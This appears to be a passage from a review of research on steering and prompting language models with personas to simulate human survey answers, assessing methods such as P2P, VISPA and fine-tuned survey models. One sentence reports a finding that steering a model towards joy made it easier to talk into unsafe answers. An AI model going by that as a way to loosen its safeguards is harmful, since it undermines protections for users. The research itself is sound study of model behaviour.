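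To check the vectors, researchers ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, and measured how far each post's activation pointed along each vector. The foundations separated in line with the human labels. This pattern was present after pretraining, and later training changed parts of it. Adding the vectors during a moral judgement shifted the models' answers predictably.

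This is better evidence against mere repetition than any of the prompting studies, because the steered model had no description of itself to repeat and the vectors worked on a different kind of text from the one they came from. The most likely explanation is that the model has learned a representation of, say, loyalty that it uses in many contexts. A profile that mentions loyalty may well work by activating the same representation.

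However, Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as only partly separate, so steering towards one can also steer towards another. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), then adding α of one also adds α × c of the other. For example, if the cosine between loyalty and authority were 0.4, adding 5 of loyalty would also add 2 of authority. A researcher therefore can't treat the two as independent. The same problem could arise between moral foundations and political ideology, which the theory links.

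Some of these side effects are desirable. Among the Norwegians, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.67, so a simulated person who became more loyal while staying indifferent to authority would be unusual. A fair test of selectivity therefore compares the model's side effects with the associations found in people, rather than requiring everything else to stay the same.

The Norwegian data allow this comparison for Gemma's loyalty vector, which raised loyalty by 5.7 points. The expected change in another foundation is its correlation with loyalty, times the loyalty gain in standard deviations, times that foundation's standard deviation. For authority, this is 0.67 × (5.7 / 4.6) × 4.5, or about 3.7 points.

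| Foundation | Change expected from human correlations | Change in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | +3.7 | +8.4 |
| Purity | +4.0 | +5.9 |
| Fairness | +1.4 | −7.8 |
| Care | +1.9 | −7.7 |

The loyalty vector moved authority more than twice as much as expected. It also moved care and fairness in the opposite direction from loyalty, although Norwegians who score high on loyalty tend to care slightly more than average about suffering and fairness. The expected figures are only a guide, because correlations between people don't establish what would happen if one person became more loyal, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

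Suchecki and Florès found a similar exaggeration with prompts. People's values influenced their simulated attitudes several times more than they should have. In both cases the model connects the attribute to other opinions, but far too strongly or in the wrong pattern.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that steering a trait had side effects beyond the trait's psychology. A vector for agreeableness made the model agree more with stereotypes. Steering towards joy, with either prompts or vectors, made it easier to talk the model into unsafe answers. Prompting for openness improved the model's handling of private information, which theories of openness would not predict.

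Such effects could easily mislead a survey researcher. If agreeable profiles endorse more stereotypes, she may report that agreeable people are more prejudiced, when the model is only agreeing with whatever statement it is given.

Activating fewer attributes at once would also help. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of 31 values and uses a separate model to score each one's relevance to the question. It then steers a small model with the vectors for the top six, one at a time, to write a comment from the viewpoint of each value. Another model reads the comments and produces the final answer. Choosing six values for each question worked better than always using Schwartz's ten.

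On a general set of test questions with Llama 2 13B, VISPA reflected the requested attribute in 37.3% of cases, compared with 37.7% for a method that prompts with personas. It was better at matching how a population's answers spread, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.23 against 0.38. In this system, the vectors helped produce a range of views but didn't express a single view more faithfully. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors, because the model that gives the final answer receives the steered comments in its prompt.

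### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking models about themselves or their opinions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether such answers match what a model does in other settings. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards extraversion or introversion and measured the result in three ways. The first was a standard multiple-choice questionnaire. The second described situations and asked the model what it would do, and GPT-4o scored the replies. The third used a classifier trained to infer personality from essays written by people, so it measured writing style.

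Both kinds of fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the situations and the writing, where vectors in a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would have picked one of the weaker methods.

Prompts with examples separated introverts from extraverts more widely than other prompts, especially in writing style. In the situations, though, nearly every answer from the extraverted model scored the maximum of 5. The model is clearly steerable, but these answers are a poor model of a person, because real extraverts sometimes stay at home.

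Describing what one would do in a situation is still a kind of self-report. A more direct test of risk aversion would offer the model a choice between a certain £50 and a chance p of winning £100, then raise p in small steps. Someone indifferent to risk switches to the gamble at p = 0.5, where both options are worth £50 on average. A model given a cautious profile should switch later, perhaps at p = 0.7.

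The switching point makes different failures easy to distinguish. If the model calls itself cautious but still switches at 0.5, the profile has changed only its self-description. If it refuses the gamble even at 0.99, it is exaggerating the trait. The prompt doesn't mention bets or probabilities, so the model has less wording to repeat. The gambles are hypothetical, and an agent spending a real budget might choose differently.

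Information that helps a model imitate people's stated opinions may not help it imitate their decisions. In Park and colleagues' study, detailed self-reports improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games with real money, though the study didn't steer a model with a named attribute.

How much this matters depends on the use. P2P is meant to reproduce survey answers, which are themselves self-reports, so it can succeed with profiles that would fail the betting test. But a health department that wants to know how many people will turn up for a vaccine needs profiles that predict what people do. An engineer who prompts an agent to be cautious with a customer's money also needs the prompt to change what the agent does, since the agent's description of itself as careful is of little use if it then takes the gamble.

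## What makes the combined profiles match human answers?

To match a survey, P2P only needs agents whose answers can be weighted to reproduce the population's answers. Theory-based attributes may help by steering the model towards the things people disagree about. But P2P might also work because its agents disagree with each other more than other simulated respondents do, whatever the reason, or because it fits the agents' weights to human data.

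### The main test

Wang and colleagues tested P2P on 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, which Pew Research Center uses to represent US adults. Each survey has 67 to 139 questions on a subject such as guns, privacy or family life. The researchers trained on 70% of the questions, validated on 15% and kept the other 15% for the final test.

P2P was compared with two baselines: profiles written from the survey's topic alone and profiles drawn at random from PERSONA. Each of the three methods supplied 300 profiles, and the same regression then weighted the agents to fit human answers to the training and validation questions. Question entropy, in the table, scores how evenly the agents' answers spread over a question's options, from 0 (all agents pick the same option) to 1 (all options are equally common).

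| Profiles | MSE on held-out questions | Typical error | EMD | Average question entropy | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2P | 0.014 | 12 points | 0.066 | 0.53 | $0.80 |
| Topic only | 0.025 | 16 points | 0.085 | 0.45 | $0.70 |
| PERSONA | 0.029 | 17 points | 0.091 | 0.43 | $1.30 |

P2P had the lowest error on all 14 surveys. Its advantage over the better baseline averaged 41%, ranging from 17% on a survey about communities to 61% on the one about trust in science. Every method used the same regression, so the advantage must come from the profiles.

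A score of 0.014 is harder to judge in absolute terms, because Wang and colleagues don't report the score for giving every option an equal share. That guess would score 0.016 on the invented trust question from the first section, where people split 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent. It would do much worse on lopsided questions, so P2P probably beats it, but by an unknown margin.

The held-out questions may also be easier than they sound. Pew often asks several questions in a row with the same stem and options, and a random split can put some of them in training and the rest in the test. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which also uses Pew questions, guards against this with a replication set that leaves out questions with a common root or nearly the same text as its development questions. A similar split for P2P would show how well it predicts questions that have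 no closely related question in the training data.

### Taking P2P apart on one survey

Most of the component tests use the panel's trust-in-science survey (Wave 42). P2P had its largest advantage on that survey, so these tests may overstate how well it works in general.

| Profiles | How the answers are combined | Held-out MSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an average American adult) | 300 draws from one prompt | 0.0918 | 30 points |
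| PERSONA | Fitted weights | 0.0362 | 19 points |
| P2P | Simple average | 0.0332 | 18 points |
| Topic only | Fitted weights | 0.0285 | 17 points |
| P2P's first 110, ten for each mode | Fitted weights | 0.0144 | 12 points |
| P2P without freeform attributes | Fitted weights | 0.0128 | 11 points |
| Full P2P | Fitted weights | 0.0087 | 9 points |

Replacing a simulated average American with P2P's varied agents cuts the typical error from 30 points to 18, and fitting the agents' weights by regression cuts it to 9. P2P depends on the regression because it deliberately generates extra profiles to produce dissent, and there is little reason to expect an equal mixture of them to resemble the public.

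Fitting to human data also helps profiles unrelated to P2P. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) describes a test of three general-purpose persona libraries on a set of economic games. The researchers left the personas and their simulated moves unchanged. They divided the outcomes into four ranges and gave more weight to the ranges that people reached more often than the simulations did. In one family of games, this weighting reduced error on separate validation data by 25% to 35% for all three libraries.

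But fitted weights can't make up for a poor set of agents. Even with them, the topic-only profiles did only slightly better than P2P's profiles did with a simple average. P2P's first 110 profiles had half the error of 300 topic-only ones. Wang and colleagues don't report simple averages for the two baselines, so it is unclear whether P2P's profiles are also better before weighting or only after it.

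The gap between the topic-only profiles and full P2P, which indicates how much the attributes contribute, is 0.0198. Removing the freeform attributes, which a model proposes after reading the questions, narrows the gap by 0.0041, or about a fifth. The remaining four-fifths come with the preset bank.

The preset bank's share of the improvement can't be attributed entirely to theory, because the bank also includes demographic attributes. P2P also prompts for profiles one mode at a time and then favours the modes that produce more disagreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the Big Five and Maslow's hierarchy.

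Some of the smaller effects are within the noise. The main table gives P2P an error of 0.011 on this survey instead of 0.0087, although both sets of runs nominally tested the same system. That difference of 0.0023 is larger than the apparent benefit of the attributes proposed for the whole survey, since removing them raised the error only to 0.0104. It is almost as large as the benefit of the attributes proposed for individual questions, since removing those raised the error to 0.0114.

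The gains from writing more profiles are uneven too. The error was 0.0100 with 170 profiles, 0.0124 with 250, 0.0090 with 290, 0.0140 with 370 and 0.0080 with 410. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains level off at about 170 profiles. Each size had only three runs, so the later figures look like noise around 0.011.

### Is it the variety?

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to variety. If every agent picks "mostly", no set of positive weights can produce a public split between "completely" and "a little". Their simulations support this, since agents did badly when they varied less than the artificial population. The published averages for the ten profile budgets they tried on the trust-in-science survey also support it. Question entropy and error have a correlation of −0.84 across those budgets, so the more varied sets generally matched people better.

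The relationship is looser across different models, which is a problem for the idea that entropy alone makes a good set of agents.

| Model | Average question entropy | Held-out MSE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.0090 | $3.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.45 | 0.0165 | $0.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.0087 | $0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.40 | 0.0226 | $0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.0149 | $1.02 |
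| Qwen, run locally | 0.19 | 0.0209 | none for API use |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has slightly more entropy than Gemini 2.0 Flash but nearly twice the error. GPT-4.1-nano has twice Qwen's entropy but slightly higher error. In the main test too, PERSONA's agents had more entropy than the topic-only agents on four of the 14 surveys, but higher error on three of those four.

One likely reason is that question entropy measures disagreement one question at a time. Suppose half of the agents answer yes to every question and the other half answer no. Entropy is then 1 on every question, the highest possible score. But any weighting of these agents predicts the same share of yes answers for vaccines as for gene editing. If 80% of people approve of one and 30% of the other, no set of weights can match both. The regression needs agents whose yes/no split changes from question to question.

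Language models seem to have less of this variety than people do. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent dimensions would account for the variation in answers to their 15 attitude questions, and found 9.7 for real Europeans, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Applying ordinary survey weights hardly changed these figures (9.9, 5.1 and 5.4). They did not test P2P, whose weights can be negative, but estimating the number of dimensions in its agents' answers would be more informative than measuring entropy alone.

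Varying the wording of profiles is no substitute either. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 topic-only profiles, grouped them by text similarity and kept one from each of 300 groups. The agents' entropy did not increase, and the error of 0.0266 was within the normal range for topic-only profiles. The same procedure made PERSONA slightly worse. People with very different biographies can give the same answers to a survey about science.

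### American profiles in Hong Kong

The most striking evidence that variety in the profiles helps is the Hong Kong experiment described earlier. With profiles written for each place, P2P's error on the World Values Survey was 0.015 for the United States, 0.014 for Great Britain and 0.024 for Hong Kong. American profiles with refitted weights had a lower error on Hong Kong's answers than the local profiles did.

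Wang and colleagues credit the greater variety of the American set, but the difference in entropy was small (0.572 against 0.548) and only slightly larger than the variation between runs for Hong Kong. Gemini may also have been trained on much more text about how Americans' opinions are related, which would make the American profiles more useful to the regression even if they were no more varied.

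The populations are also fairly similar on these questions. The share of Americans choosing an option has a correlation of 0.85 with the share in Hong Kong, so American profiles are often a good starting point. The Hong Kong profiles did better more often where the populations differ more, but both sets of profiles tend to make larger errors there and lean towards the American answer. The experiment therefore shows that matching the location is often unnecessary when a researcher has local answers to fit the weights, but it doesn't show that she can do without information about Hong Kong.

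Other teams disagree about whether to aim for variety or representativeness. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code to cover as wide a range of traits and opinions as possible. The paper reports that the resulting personas match real trait distributions better than baselines designed to mirror human statistics. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) concludes that personas based on behavioural data help when they represent the population, and recommends checking how well they match it.

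Whether the agents need to be representative depends on how the researcher combines their answers. Averaging the answers requires a representative set. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), for example, simulates Moldova by sampling real Moldovan respondents, turning each one's answers into a persona and averaging the results. If the researcher fits weights instead, the set can start out unrepresentative, as long as its agents disagree in the right ways.

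### The missing experiment

None of these tests compares theory-based attributes with arbitrary ones. A fair comparison would use three attribute banks: the core demographic attributes alone, the core attributes plus P2P's theoretical modes, and the core attributes plus an equal number of arbitrary modes, with attributes such as star sign, favourite season and preferred breakfast.

Everything else would have to be the same, including the number of modes and profiles, the writing prompt, the sampling rule, the regression and the split of questions. The attribute learner should be off, because it could add trust in science to all three banks and hide the difference between them. Running each bank three times on all 14 surveys would cost about $100 at P2P's usual price.

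If the arbitrary bank did as well as the theoretical one, the match with human answers would be due to the sampling, the demographics or the regression. If the theoretical bank did better, its agents would probably also be more varied, so the researchers should compare subsets of agents with equal entropy. Any remaining advantage would mean that theory produces a more useful kind of disagreement, not just more of it.

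The comparison should also add the imaginary respondent who answers at random to the two baselines. On the 14 surveys, adding one to P2P's agents lowered the average MSE from 0.0142 to 0.0130, although EMD got slightly worse. The baselines have less varied agents, so adding one might improve their results more. If it did, part of P2P's lead would come from variety that random answers can also provide.

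*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design. It benchmarks several ways of choosing attributes for a given survey question and examines whether the amount of human disagreement on a question explains how well persona prompting works. Using its attribute lists in P2P's sampling and regression would answer much of the question about theory.

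### Models trained on survey answers

Human data can also be used to train the model itself. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned models on country-level survey results so that the probability they give each answer option matches the share of people who chose it. Wang and colleagues compared P2P with a version of this method built on Llama 3 8B. Both methods learned from general, religious and ethical questions in the World Values Survey and then predicted answers about political interest and culture.

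The fine-tuned model scored 0.78 for similarity to the human distribution (1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence), while P2P scored 0.75 in the United States, 0.74 in Great Britain and 0.71 in Hong Kong. But P2P with its usual regression correctly identified the most popular option for 49% to 63% of questions, compared with 43% for the fine-tuned model.

Wang and colleagues stress that P2P used less than 3% of the training data. This is accurate, but mostly because the fine-tuned model covered more countries. It was trained on 8,427 entries across 46 countries, or about 183 per country, while P2P used 172 to 185 for each of its three. P2P would need roughly as much data as the fine-tuned model to cover all 46.

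The scores also come from different sets of countries, and P2P had a more capable underlying model. The comparison shows that P2P is a reasonable choice for someone who wants answers for one country and can't train a model, but it doesn't show that P2P learns more from the same data. Cao and colleagues also say that even their best models struggle, especially with unseen questions, so the standard for comparison isn't high.

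The other comparison is with SubPOP-FT, which predicts how demographic subgroups of Americans answer surveys. It comes from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), which reports that training on survey data brought predictions 32% to 46% closer to human answers than the best baselines. The model's training set contains about 70,000 pairs of a subgroup and its answers, from 53 waves of the American Trends Panel.

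Wang and colleagues used both methods to predict how 22 subgroups answered 208 questions from 13 surveys. P2P fitted a separate set of weights to each subgroup's answers to training questions from the same survey, while SubPOP-FT was not trained on any answers from the survey it was predicting.

Despite this advantage, the standard version of P2P did worse than SubPOP-FT, with an MSE of 0.025 compared with 0.018. Adding the random respondent reduced P2P's error to 0.019. The best of eight versions, which used GPT-4o to answer the questions, reached 0.017, slightly better than SubPOP-FT. But choosing the best of eight after seeing the results favours P2P, so the results support at most a tie.

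P2P had much lower errors than SubPOP-FT on 16 questions from the World Values Survey (0.009 to 0.013, compared with 0.025). However, P2P had again fitted its weights to answers from that survey programme, whereas SubPOP-FT had trained only on Pew surveys. Subgroup data made little difference on these questions. With the random respondent included, fitting weights to each subgroup gave an error of 0.0088, and using one set of weights for the whole US population gave 0.0092. A method can therefore get a good subgroup score here while predicting the same answers for men and women, or for old and young.

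Larger training sets might favour fine-tuning. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained two open models on about 2.9 million responses from over 400,000 people. On experiments outside their training data, the models had errors 30% and 26% smaller than GPT-4o's. Most social scientists don't have that much data, but they could use a model someone else has trained.

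### Correcting the answers directly

No independent team seems to have published a replication of P2P. All the published results are from Wang and colleagues, who listed the paper as under review in 2026. Several newer methods also combine profiles with human data and suggest alternatives to P2P's regression.

One option is to adjust the agents' answers without changing their weights. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities and some issues on which it departs from its party. The most engaged personas state no departures, while the least engaged depart often. The method then shifts the answer probabilities to match human totals, both overall and by party, while keeping the personas in the same order on each question. Because the method is fitted to these totals,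 the informative test is whether simulated members of the same party differ from one another as much as real members do.

Another option, called rectification, is to ask a small sample of people the question and use their answers to correct the simulation. Suppose 70% of a large simulated population says yes. A researcher surveys 200 real people and finds that 50% say yes, while the model predicted 64% for those same people. The model overestimated by 14 points, so she lowers the population estimate from 70% to 56%. Practical versions also adjust how much weight they give the model's predictions on each question.

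*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) combines this correction with prompting and fine-tuning, and reports that even a small number of human answers can reduce the bias. Rectification can also provide valid confidence intervals, which P2P doesn't. But it requires human answers to the exact question the researcher is studying, while P2P needs answers only to other questions in the survey. If she can afford to ask 200 people, rectification is the safer choice.

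### A benchmark and a way to fill gaps

Wang and colleagues propose two uses for P2P. The first is as the zero-demographic benchmark described earlier, which is useful only if the methods being compared have access to the same human answers. P2P fits its weights to 85% of the survey, while a simulation based on census records may use none of it. A demographic method that does worse than P2P may have had less data, and might do better than P2P if it could fit its weights to the same questions.

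The second use is to estimate how people would have answered a question before anyone asked it. Suppose a survey introduced a question in its latest wave and a researcher wants estimates for the previous wave too. She can fit the agents to the earlier population using the questions that appear in both waves.

She could predict the earlier answers from the agents alone, or she could start from the later answers and use the agents only to estimate the change:

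earlier share = later share + Σ wⱼ × dⱼ

Here dⱼ is 1 if agent j picked the option and 0 if it didn't, and the weights wⱼ add up to zero so that the shares still add up to 100%. If 60% agreed in the later wave and the weighted sum of the agents' answers is −4 points, the estimate for the earlier wave is 56%.

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on US answers to two waves of the World Values Survey by hiding earlier answers they already had. The table shows the results on 16 questions not used to create the agents, with 72 shared questions used for fitting.

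| Method | MSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone, best version | 0.0097 | 9.8 points |
| Assume nothing changed | 0.0036 | 6.0 points |
| Later answers plus estimated change | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |

The agents alone were much less accurate than assuming that opinion had not changed. Using them to estimate the change reduced the MSE by 12%, or the typical error by about a third of a percentage point. The MSE reduction was larger (23%) on questions whose wording P2P was given when it created the agents. This could be worthwhile for a researcher with a long series to fill in, but nearly all of the accuracy comes from the real answers in the later wave.

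Wang and colleagues limit their main claim to new questions within one survey, with the same population, subject and moment in time. Their results support this limit. When P2P learned from a random selection of World Values Survey questions, its error was 0.015 in the United States and 0.014 in Great Britain. The errors rose to 0.022 and 0.025 when it had to predict answers to political questions from questions on other subjects, though some of the increase may be because the political questions are harder.
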